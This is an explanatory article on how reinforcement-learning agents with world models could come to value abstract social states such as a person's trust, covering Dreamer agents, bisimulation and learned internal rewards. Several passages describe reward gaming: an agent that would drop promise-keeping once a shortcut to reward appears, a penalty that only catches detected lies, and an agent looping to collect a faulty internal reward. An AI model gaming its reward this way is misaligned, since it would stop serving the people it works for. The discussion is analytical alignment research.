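# Intrinsic reward for abstract and social states in model-based reinforcement learning

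## Reward, value and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent receives a reward after each action, and over many trials it shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward in total. The rule that produces the rewards is called the reward function. Designers can write it only in terms of quantities that a sensor or a few lines of code can detect, such as the charge in a battery, the points in a game, or a face with the corners of the mouth turned up. They usually care about things that are harder to detect, such as whether a machine in the home keeps its promises and deserves the trust of the people who live with it. Research on intrinsic reward for abstract and social states concerns this gap between what designers can detect and what they care about, and whether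 an agent that learns a model of its world can close it.

A hypothetical household robot shares a flat with a woman named Ana. Its makers have built in two signals. One reads 1 while the battery is charging and 0 otherwise. The other comes from a fixed smile detector in the camera software and reads 1 while a smiling face is in view and 0 otherwise. The robot's reward at each moment is the sum of the two signals, and it has no other source of reward. But its makers want it to value the state "Ana trusts me", which neither signal measures.

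### States, rewards and values

At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, which includes everything that affects what happens next: where the robot stands, how full its battery is, what Ana is doing and what she thinks of the robot. The robot takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, and the world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. The robot chooses its actions according to a policy, $\pi$, which gives each action a probability in each state.

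A single reward says little about whether an action was wise. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, has the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. It can hover over a dense cluster of users and collect high reward until its battery dies, or it can fly off to recharge, earn less for a while and come out ahead over the whole mission. So the quantity that the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. From step 0 onwards the return $G$ is

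$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight on later rewards falls off. Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates its effect with a corridor of three cells, where the only reward is a 1 for stepping out at the far end. For an agent in the middle cell, both directions are worth 0 when $\gamma = 0$, since neither brings a reward on the next step. When $\gamma = 1$, both are worth 1, since the agent can turn round later and still reach the goal. The two directions differ in value only when $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, heading straight for the goal is worth 0.9 and a first step the wrong way is worth about 0.73.

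The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends only on the next reward and the value of the next state, a relationship that the mathematician Richard Bellman put into an equation.

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $V(s)$ is the value of $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over everything that might happen next, given the agent's policy and chance in the world. The brackets contain the next reward, $R$, and the value of the next state, $V(s')$, which the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces slightly because it is one step away.

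A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward. Suppose the robot is waiting in the hall as Ana's key turns in the lock. Both detectors read 0 and will still read 0 on the next step, but that step will certainly take the robot into a state with a value of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the current state has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

Much of the argument about social motivation in machines depends on distinguishing reward from value. The robot's makers wrote the reward function, which returns a number whether or not the robot has learned anything. The robot has to estimate the true values from experience, and "value function" will mean this learned estimate, which can be wrong. The true values depend on the reward function, so if it returned 0 everywhere, they would all be 0 as well.

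All this rests on the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that we can express anything we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing expected total reward. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The conjecture seems harmless when the goal is a full battery, but when the goal is trust, it's much less obvious what the reward should be, let alone how to compute it.

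### What a world model adds

An agent can learn a policy and a value function by trial and error, but it may need an enormous number of trials, which is a serious drawback in a home. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that physical trials are slow, costly and sometimes unsafe, and that many real situations cannot be reset. For example, a robot cannot reset Ana's trust after breaking a promise. If it had to break several hundred promises to learn the effects, she would soon get rid of it.

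Model-based reinforcement learning offers a way round this. The agent learns a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and does much of its practising inside that model. Zhu notes that researchers now use the term "world model" loosely, applying it to video generators and many sorts of learned simulators, but the narrower meaning is enough here.

The robot cannot observe the state $S_t$ directly, so the model uses the history of its camera images, sounds and battery readings to build a compact internal code for the current situation, called the latent state. Zhu distinguishes the state, which belongs to the environment, from the latent state, which the agent constructs. The two need not match one to one. Whether Ana trusts the robot is a fact about Ana, and the robot's latent state can hold at most a guess about it, based on what she has said and done. It may not hold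 even that guess, but there is some reason to hope it will. If Ana's trust affects what she does next, such as whether she hands over the spare keys, a model that keeps track of it will predict her behavior better than one that doesn't.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the best-known working system of this type. An encoder network compresses each sensory input into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a running memory of earlier steps. The code and the memory together form the latent state. The model uses the memory to predict the next code before the next input arrives. Other networks use the whole latent state to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the original input. Training reduces the differences between these outputs and what the agent recorded.

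The agent learns to act by training two further networks. The actor is the policy, which maps a latent state to an action. The critic is the value function, which maps a latent state to an estimate of the return. Both learn from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latent states that the world model generates without any action in the real world. Each rollout starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and its reward, and this repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The critic's estimate at the end of the rollout stands in for all later reward. Training moves the critic's estimates towards the returns from these rollouts, and makes an action more likely if the return that followed it exceeded the critic's estimate.

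The agent relies heavily on the critic to estimate long-term reward. Hafner and his co-authors set the discount factor at 0.997, so a reward 300 steps away is still weighted at about 40 per cent. If reward arrived at a steady rate, roughly 95 per cent of the return would come after the end of a 16-step rollout, and only the critic would account for it. For something like trust, which takes weeks to build and brings benefits over months, nearly all of the estimated value would come from the critic's learned estimate.

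When the robot imagines bringing Ana a cup of tea, nobody actually smiles, so the detector gives no signal. Zhu points out that simulated experience needs its own reward signal, from a learned reward predictor or some other evaluator. DreamerV3 uses a learned predictor, a network that has learned which latent states went with reward in the past. The actor therefore trains on predicted rewards inside a learned world model. Either the predictor or the world model may be wrong, and errors add up over a long rollout and skew the agent's choices. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists this problem as model exploitation.

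The scheme still works well. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on a fixed set of recordings and improved its policy purely in imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 still obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Engineers have also applied the approach to drones, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), on the control of agile quadrotors, takes DreamerV3 as the representative framework. But in all of these cases a program could compute the reward from the game or the simulator, and none of them needed a reward for what a person believes.

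### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has two meanings in this literature, the older of which comes from psychology. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) quotes the founders of self-determination theory, who say that an intrinsically motivated person does something "for its inherent satisfactions" and not for a separate consequence such as praise or money. In this sense, the question would be whether the robot seeks Ana's trust for its own sake or only as a means to more smiles.

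In the second sense, a reward is intrinsic if the agent computes it internally. Latyshev and Panov note that this computation can use the agent's internal representations and world model as well as the record of states and actions. The agent in Murphy's diagram computes every reward internally, by comparing its internal state with its goal, but Murphy reserves the term "intrinsic reward" for a narrower group, mainly bonuses for exploration and curiosity. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, follows Singh and colleagues in dividing internal rewards into extrinsic ones, which depend on outside resources, and intrinsic ones, which derive from the agent's own history and model. The robot's battery signal would presumably be extrinsic under this division.

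From here on, "intrinsic reward" means, in a broad computational sense, any reward that the agent's own machinery computes, as opposed to a score that comes with a task. Both of the robot's wired-in signals qualify. The phrase "for its own sake" covers the psychological sense. The two senses differ, since a robot might compute all of its reward internally and still value Ana's trust only as a means to her smile.

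### A state with no detector

A primitive signal is a quantity that fixed, unlearned circuitry or code can detect directly, such as charging current, a smile or a knock on the bumper. An abstract state is a condition that no fixed detector picks out, so the agent can represent it only through concepts it has learned. "The kitchen is ready for guests" is abstract because a ready kitchen can look many ways, some of which would count as a mess in another household. Even with a simple goal, such as Murphy's example of shearing a sheep for its wool in Minecraft, it can be hard to tell from any single moment of play whether the agent has done it.

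A social state is an abstract state that depends on what others feel, believe or intend, such as "Ana is disappointed" or "Ana means to sell the flat". "Ana trusts me", where "me" is the robot, is a difficult case because it consists largely of her expectations about the robot, including what it will do when she is out of the room. Her expression may not show whether she trusts it, since she could frown at a tax form while trusting the robot completely, or smile at it politely and still lock the study door.

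The makers could try to add a third detector, but a fixed rule responds only to the evidence that reaches it. In the short essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The reward function can respond only to lies that are detected, so the two penalties are the same, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. A detector for trust would likewise respond only to displays of trust.

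Part of the literature looks to neuroscience because people seem to have got past this obstacle somehow. Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function consists of innate drives, such as the badness of pain and the goodness of food when hungry, and is located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. That reward function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. This view of the brain is a common working assumption, but it is contested. A reply below the essay calls it "definitely controversial" and attributes much of the dispute to definitions. The brain does not use the exact algorithms that computer scientists now publish as reinforcement learning. It is far easier to argue that the brain does reinforcement learning in the broad sense, which covers anything that obeys Thorndike's law of effect, the finding that animals repeat what has brought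 them satisfaction. Arguments that borrow from the brain mostly require only this broad sense, plus the claim that some fixed circuitry supplies the reward.

If no fixed detector responds to Ana's trust, the robot could still learn to seek it in two ways. The state could gain value, if the reward function still responds only to smiles and charging but the robot learns that reward tends to follow when Ana trusts it. Or the state could gain reward itself, if something the robot has learned becomes an input to the reward function.

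## How value spreads from a primitive signal to an abstract state

A state that brings no reward of its own can still acquire value if reward tends to follow it. Suppose the robot's dock is in a room that Ana keeps locked. If she trusts the robot, she unlocks the room, and the robot then drives to the dock to charge. For simplicity, charging gives a single reward of 1 and ends the episode, each stage takes one time step, and the example leaves out the smile detector.

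At the dock the next reward is 1 and nothing follows it, so that state is worth 1. The unlocked room gives no reward but leads to the dock, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. One step further back, "Ana trusts me" is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, even though no sensor in the robot responds to trust.

### Learning the values by hand

Those are the true values. The robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every state and corrects its estimates by temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

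$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it goes half way.

On the first trip, the estimates for trust and the unlocked room stay at 0 because each leads to a state whose estimate is still 0. Only the dock's estimate changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, the unlocked room leads to the dock, whose estimate is now 0.5, so the room's target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and its estimate rises halfway, to 0.225. The estimate for trust first rises on the third trip, when its target is $0.9 \times 0.225$, or about 0.20, and its estimate goes from 0 to about 0.10.

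| After trip | Ana trusts me | Room unlocked | At the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Value moves back along the chain by one state per trip, and the estimate for trust comes within 0.01 of its true value after thirteen trips.

The update rule uses only a state, a reward and a next state, and it works equally well if a world model supplies them. Suppose the robot's model predicts every stage correctly after the first trip. (A real neural network would need far more experience than one trip.) The robot can then sit on its dock, imagine the chain twelve times, and reach the same estimates as after thirteen real trips, without Ana having to unlock the door again. It could also work backwards from the dock with a learning rate of 1, and a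 single imagined pass would then give 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

### The same calculation in Dreamer

The Dreamer agents do this with neural networks instead of a table. A small network called the reward head learns to predict reward. For the robot, it would learn to output 1 for charging and 0 for everything else, including Ana's trust.

In each imagined rollout, the world model supplies the latent states and the reward head labels them with predicted rewards. To turn these labels into a training target, Hafner and colleagues use the λ-return. With the steps numbered as in the Bellman equation, it reads

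$$G^{\lambda}_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\,[\,(1-\lambda)\,V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G^{\lambda}_{t+1}\,]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended, and at the last imagined step $G^{\lambda}$ is the critic's estimate. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on rewards later in the rollout versus the critic's estimate for the next state. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the one-step target from the table, while at $\lambda = 1$ it adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end.

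DreamerV3 uses $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose the robot's critic outputs 0 everywhere but its reward head is already accurate. Calculated backward along an imagined rollout, the return is 1 at the dock, $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 1 = 0.855$ in the unlocked room, and $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.855$, or about 0.73, in the state where Ana trusts the robot. The trust state therefore gets most of its value from the first rollout and the rest as the critic's estimates rise.

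DreamerV3's critic trains on these returns. It predicts a distribution of returns, because the same situation can turn out well or badly, and uses the average as the value. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on stored sequences of real experience, with less weight, which helps where rewards are hard to predict. They set the output weights of the reward head and critic to zero at the start, because random weights can produce large false predictions of reward that delay learning.

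The actor learns from the advantage, which is the λ-return minus the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic rates the robot's present situation at 0.5, and in one rollout the robot keeps a promise to water the plants, gains Ana's trust and ends with a return of 0.73. The advantage is 0.23, so training makes promise-keeping more likely in that situation, even though the reward head still outputs 0 for a kept promise.

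Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4 in three stages. They first train the world model on video, then add the reward head and an initial policy, and finally freeze the main network while the policy and critic learn in imagination. The network is designed so that the agent's task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Without that restriction, a model trained on recordings in which the robot tried to charge and usually succeeded might predict an open door whatever the robot did.

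In hour-long games of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Gemma 3, a vision-language model that the same team trained to imitate human players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Training in imagination helped more with harder milestones. This is weaker evidence that value can spread along long chains than it looks, because the agent followed a fixed list of prompts through intermediate tasks, each with its own reward. Value therefore never had to spread all the way back from the diamond to the first tree.

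Long delays before a reward would make it hard for trust to gain value. If the robot took one step per second and discounted as DreamerV3 does, a reward an hour away would count for about one fifty-thousandth of an immediate one. If trust between the robot and Ana led to a reward only a week later, it would have practically no value. The robot's makers would need a discount factor much closer to 1, or much longer steps, for charging to give trust any noticeable value.

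### What the latent state has to preserve

The critic can value trust only if the latent state encodes it. If the encoder produced the same code whether or not Ana trusted the robot, and she trusted it half the time, the critic's best output would be 0.405 in both cases.

Bisimulation defines exactly which situations an encoder can safely merge. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done. Two histories are equivalent if, for every action, they give the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group of equivalent next histories. The coarsest grouping that meets this condition drops as much detail as possible while preserving optimal control.

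The color of Ana's cardigan doesn't affect charging, so two histories that differ only in that color belong in the same abstract state. Her trust in the robot does affect charging, even though the immediate reward in the hall is 0 with or without it. If the robot asks her to open the charging room, the door opens only if she trusts it, and the open door leads to the dock. Distinctions between states therefore spread back along the same chain as value does. Being on the dock differs from being off it in reward, an open door differs from a locked one in whether the robot can reach the dock, and trust differs from distrust in whether the door opens.

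Freed and colleagues train an encoder towards this condition by replacing the part of Dreamer that reconstructs the camera image. The latent state must instead predict the reward, and must predict the next latent state as accurately as a second network that receives the full history. If the encoder has dropped something useful, the second network predicts better, and the method trains the encoder to reduce that gap. An encoder that stored the whole history would also meet both requirements, so the method limits how much the latent state can hold. On standard control tasks with moving visual clutter added, the method achieved the highest average return of those they compared. On robot manipulation in front of real indoor scenes, it did about as well as a small DreamerV3 with less than a third of the learned parameters.

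When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's latent states, they found that its performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. Reconstruction preserves a lot of detail regardless of the task, which could help with a fact like trust, whose usefulness shows up late. But it also uses capacity on the leaves of roadside trees as readily as on traffic lights, an example from Freed and colleagues. Ana's distrust might show only as a short pause before she answers, which affects a few pixels in a few frames.

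Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general proposition that a latent state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. The reward signal's own contribution seems to vary. In a navigation task, *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) found that predicting reward added almost nothing to what the encoder had learned from predicting transitions. Such an encoder might retain information about trust simply because trust changes what Ana does.

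The robot also has to track trust mostly from memory. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for landmarks in a maze after losing sight of them. They gave a DreamerV3-style agent an explicit memory of the landmarks' locations and updated it as the agent moved in imagination. When only the actor and critic had direct access to this memory, the average return in the larger maze was 23.37. It rose to 30.37 when the reward head also had access and received extra training on imagined futures. In a smaller maze, direct access raised a score for anticipating reward at remembered, out-of-view landmarks from 0.154 to 0.587. But in a second simulator, giving the reward head access to a memory that stayed fixed during the rollout cut the return from 18.52 to 3.37. A robot that remembers an unlocked door would likewise have to update that memory when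 it imagines Ana locking up for the night.

### Longer skills and coarser states

The detail a latent state needs also depends on how long the agent's planned actions last. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) define bisimulation over skills, which are behaviours lasting many steps. Two histories are equivalent, and so belong to the same group, if the same skills are available in both and each skill gives the same expected reward and the same discounted chances of ending in each group. A driver who plans turn by turn must track the current lane, but one who plans with a single skill for getting to the shop needs to know only roughly where in the city the car is. Huang and colleagues prove that joining skills end to end never requires a finer grouping of states and can allow a coarser one.

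They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using skills of 5 to 20 steps and limiting the number of bits in the latent state. As the limit tightened, planning failed first with the shortest skills. With 20-step skills, a 56-bit latent state recorded the robot's position more accurately than a 121-bit state did with 5-step skills ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The longer skills let the encoder drop joint angles and velocities and keep what changes slowly. Trust changes more slowly than almost anything else in the flat, so planning over long skills should favour keeping it, although 20 steps in a maze are very different from a month with Ana. Skills don't solve the discounting problem either, because the definition still discounts every elementary step within a skill.

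On six tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data, the method succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time on average. It had the second-best average rank of seven methods, behind HIQL at 71.3 per cent. The method has no value function. It searches through sequences of skills and adds up the predicted rewards, so a state like trust would never receive a stored value and would matter only when a plan that passed through it scored well.

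### Predicting value instead of the next state

Hu and Xu (2026) go further in *VPFlow* and train the latent states only to predict value. Their agent learns from recordings to reach any chosen goal. If a recording reaches the goal $d$ steps later, and reaching it earns a reward of 1, the discounted return is $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the dock as the goal, this gives the figures from Ana's flat: 0.81 two steps away, 0.9 one step away and 1 on arrival. (In practice, Hu and Xu give a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal, which ranks the states in the same order.) They can calculate the targets directly, so value doesn't have to spread backwards from one estimate to the next.

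Across 17 OGBench datasets that give the agent the state directly, VPFlow succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, against 32.9 per cent for the best of the simpler methods that plan without a model. On 13 datasets of camera images, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. When Hu and Xu trained the same system to predict its next latent state accurately, the prediction error fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, but success fell from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on one task and from 79.2 to 0 on another.

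That second result is weaker evidence against predicting states than it seems, because the encoder had found a trivial solution in which its codes became very easy to predict but useless for the task. Hu and Xu's system has none of the usual safeguards against this. The comparison still shows that a model can be wrong about the next state and good for planning, as long as it ranks the possible futures correctly.

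The better a latent state suits the charging task, the less of Ana's trust it may contain beyond her willingness to open a door. Suppose that in one situation Ana trusts the robot, in another it is holding a key it stole from her, and the dock is two steps away in both. Both situations are worth 0.81, so a latent state trained only to predict the value of charging can represent them identically. Bisimulation is stricter and would separate them if asking Ana for help led to different results, but it can also ignore any feature of trust that doesn't affect reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) warn in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* that representations built around a reward may discard features that other tasks need.

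### When the link breaks

The robot's choices depend on the difference between the value of its situation with Ana's trust and without it. While she controls the only door, that difference is $0.81 - 0 = 0.81$. Suppose the robot discovers a service hatch that also gets it from the hall to the dock in two steps. The hall is now worth 0.81 whether or not Ana trusts the robot, so the difference is 0. If the hatch takes only one step, both values rise to 0.9, and the critic's estimate for "Ana trusts me" goes up even though her trust no longer makes any difference to the hall's value. If keeping promises takes the robot any time or energy, training will now push the actor to stop keeping them.

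Trust can also stop leading to reward. Suppose the landlord fits a new lock and Ana has no key, though she trusts the robot as much as ever. Her trust now leads to a locked door, which has a value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each failed request halves the estimated value of her trust, which drops from 0.81 to about 0.05 after four requests. Once the world model predicts that the door will stay shut, imagined rollouts can remove the remaining value without any more requests, so imagination speeds up the loss of value as well as its spread.

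Value can also spread to a new state that resembles a valued one, though resemblance alone does not make the value last. If Ana's neighbour Ben starts to trust the robot, the latent state may look much as it does when Ana trusts it, in which case the critic will give it a similar value. But Ben has no key, and the estimate will fall towards 0 as the robot learns this. Byrnes calls this kind of spread downstream generalization because it happens in the value function, downstream of the reward function. In a companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of a brain whose innate circuitry penalizes the sight of a large spider but cannot detect one that is nearby and out of view. At first the animal avoids both situations because they are similar. But the hidden spider triggers no penalty, so the animal learns that a hidden spider is fine and that it can feel better by closing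 its eyes. The hidden spider should still keep as much negative value as the chance of its coming back into view justifies.

One objection is that learned values can persist after the rewards that produced them stop. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though their innate reward function would reward it. They judge the plan with their learned values, so they never take the drug and never receive the reward that would change those values. A robot that had come to value Ana's trust might never try the hatch for the same reason. But this protection depends on the robot not exploring the hatch, and an agent with a good world model can explore it in imagination. The makers could instead stop updating the value function once the robot valued trust. Byrnes considers the simplest version, which stops all such learning after a set time, but thinks it is too crude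 to work.

The mechanism gives trust instrumental value, as a key has value to someone who wants to get through a door. This is useful because the robot has a reason to keep its promises as long as Ana's goodwill is the easiest route to the dock, and she may see no difference between it and a robot that valued her trust for its own sake. Connecting the smile detector would give trust a second source of instrumental value, which would last only as long as the robot's learning links her trust to smiles. For trust to keep its value without its links to the dock and smiles, something the robot had learned would have to feed into the reward function itself, which Byrnes calls upstream generalization.

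## When the reward itself generalizes

Someone who puzzles over a remark for an hour and then realizes it was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing around them has changed. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives this as an example of reward that comes merely from thinking. Most reinforcement learning systems don't produce this kind of reward, because their reward functions depend only on a score or sensor reading, whatever the agent has worked out.

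Upstream generalization adds a learned predictor that takes the agent's latent state as input and passes its output to the reward function. A robot built this way could find a note from Ana about the plants it watered, infer that she is pleased, and receive a reward immediately, without seeing her face.

Byrnes's spider example shows why a brain might need such an arrangement. A spider in view and a spider that has just run under the sofa are about equally dangerous. Evolution can build a circuit that detects the visible spider, at least crudely, by responding to certain shapes and skittering movements, though it will also respond to centipedes and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. But the animal represents the hidden spider only as a belief, and the brain stores beliefs in a code that it learns during life. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) compares this code to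 a vast set of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genes cannot specify a connection to the entry for a hidden spider because they cannot determine in advance which entry that will be, a difficulty known as the problem of grounding.

An animal that generalizes only downstream of the reward can escape the penalty for seeing a spider by closing its eyes. But if a predictor has learned to respond to the idea of a spider nearby, the penalty continues with the eyes closed. The value function can then learn from that penalty, and the animal does better to leave the room.

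### The short-term predictor

Byrnes calls the device that does this a short-term predictor. It is an ordinary supervised learner with two inputs and one output. The first input, the context, is whatever the world model currently represents, relevant or not. The output predicts what one particular wired-in signal will be a fraction of a second later. The second input, the supervisor, is normally that signal itself, which serves as the correct answer when it arrives.

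Suppose the makers attach a predictor to the robot's smile detector, with the latent state as its context. The first time Ana comes home and smiles, the predictor outputs 0 and the detector reads 1. The error strengthens the predictor's response to whatever was active in the latent state, such as the code for her face, her voice or her good mood. After enough smiles, the predictor outputs nearly 1 whenever those codes are active, whether or not the robot can see her.

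The reward function then needs a rule for choosing between the two signals. Let $d$ be the detector's reading and $\hat d$ the predictor's output, and let the gate $g$ be 1 when Ana's face is in clear view and 0 when it isn't. The smile part of the robot's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{smile}} = g\,d + (1-g)\,\hat d$$

The detector sets the signal when Ana is in view. When she is laughing on the phone behind a closed door, the predictor's output replaces the missing signal, so an output of 0.7 gives the robot a signal of 0.7. Byrnes calls this second setting "defer-to-predictor mode" and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because predicting the signal produces it.

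The same gate controls learning:

$$\hat d \leftarrow \hat d + \alpha\, g\,(d - \hat d)$$

Without the gate, the predictor would unlearn its response to Ana's unseen good mood. The detector outputs 0 whenever no face is in view, and each 0 would train the predictor toward 0. Suppose the predictor's output starts at 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each absence reduces the output by a tenth of its current value, so it falls to 0.59 after five absences, 0.35 after ten and $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, after twenty. With the gate closed, the learning rate is effectively zero, and the output is still 1 after two thousand absences.

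The gate has to open for negative examples as well as positive ones. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a person-detecting model that learns only when wired-in heuristics for things like faces and voices fire. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. Taken literally, this description means the model never trains on examples without a person, so it could fit all its data by outputting 1 for everything. The 2024 essay avoids this problem by having the predictor learn whenever the animal is paying attention to what it sees, with or without a spider. The predictor learns nothing from daydreams, but it learns from seeing a bare table that bare tables are harmless. For the same reason, the robot's gate has to open for any clear view of Ana's face, including when she frowns.

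Attention also determines what the predictor learns about. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. If the daydream continued, the predictor would learn to link alarm with the singer. In his account, the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, so the predictor learns from thoughts about the spider instead.

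A real gate would probably let some absences through as corrections. If it let through one in ten, the robot's response to Ana's unseen good mood would fall to 0.81 after twenty absences and to about 0.12 after two hundred. The gate would therefore slow forgetting but not prevent it, and the robot would need to see her smile from time to time to restore the response.

Dreamer's reward head is also a learned predictor, but training keeps correcting it towards the rewards in the agent's stored experience, which still come from the fixed reward function. If the head predicted 0.7 for Ana laughing behind a door, the stored reward would be 0 and training would lower the prediction to 0, as it should for a network trained to predict reward.

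If the makers gave a Dreamer-style robot the gated predictor as well, the stored reward would itself be 0.7. The reward head would learn to predict 0.7, and the critic would spread value back to earlier states. The robot would then still be rewarded for Ana's unseen good mood even if it found another way to its dock or the landlord changed the lock.

Whether Ana's trust would also bring some of that reward depends on how the latent state represents it. A predictor attached to a smile detector responds to whatever goes with smiling. If the world model represents "Ana trusts me" and "Ana is smiling" with similar codes, trust will bring some reward. If it doesn't, the agent will get more reward when Ana is cheerful but locks her study than when she trusts the agent but is frowning at her tax form.

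### An internal reward that outlasts the caregiver

Children often go on doing what their parents praised after the parents have left the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an agent that does something similar, using the same kind of switch. Its total reward is

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment and $R_s$ is the social reward from a caregiver. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. $R_i$ comes from an internal social reward model, a neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards from the current state and action.

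The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square in random places. Each episode has 20 steps, and on each step the agent can turn on the spot or move forward. Each move forward gives a reward of $-0.045$. The caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the green square, and a new grid then appears. Ignoring discounting, a green square four moves straight ahead is worth $0.4 - 4 \times 0.045 = 0.22$ with the caregiver present. Without the caregiver, the same trip is worth $-0.18$, so the agent does best by never moving forward.

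An ordinary agent learned exactly that. After 6,000 episodes with the caregiver, it was reaching the green square regularly, but its performance quickly dropped to zero once the caregiver left. The other agent had an internal model trained on the caregiver's stored rewards, including the many zeros, in batches that balanced rewards of different sizes. When the caregiver left, the model's output became the reward, and for another 6,000 episodes the agent reached the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

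Freezing the policy when the caregiver left would also have preserved the behaviour, so Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether the internal reward could support new learning. They trained agents in grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five, without the caregiver. One agent had its policy frozen, a second kept learning from its internal reward, and a third continued to receive the caregiver's true rewards. Over ten runs, the agent with the internal reward did significantly better than the frozen agent (p < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the agent with the true rewards (p = 0.32), though ten runs could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. The pattern was the same on hand-designed grids, except for one where all the agents were already close to the maximum.

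Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's explanation is also the best engineering argument for generalizing the reward rather than the policy. A policy must get a whole sequence of actions right, while a reward model only has to score one action in one state. The reward model may therefore still be accurate in a new setting where the policy fails, and the agent can use it to learn a new policy.

In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping. A second character walked to the green square whenever it had a clear path, but a boulder blocked the way. The agent could pick up and move the boulder, and received social reward only when the other character arrived. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model kept helping in grids it had not seen before.

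The method failed when the internal model had too little training. With a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of goals it reached fell. The model wrongly rewarded certain movements, and the agent learned to walk in loops to collect that reward. More experience with the caregiver reduced such errors. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's test error about tenfold.

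These experiments show that a learned reward can outlast its source and support new behaviour. However, the caregiver's reward was much simpler than a reward for trust, because it depended only on where a character stood, which the network could read directly from the grid. The agent also had no world model and received internal reward only for what it did in the grid, never for a thought or an inference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that real praise poses a further difficulty, because a caregiver might well praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, and the agent would then learn to value moving boulders. If Ana praised the robot each time it watered the plants, it could come to value watering them, whether or not she still wanted it to.

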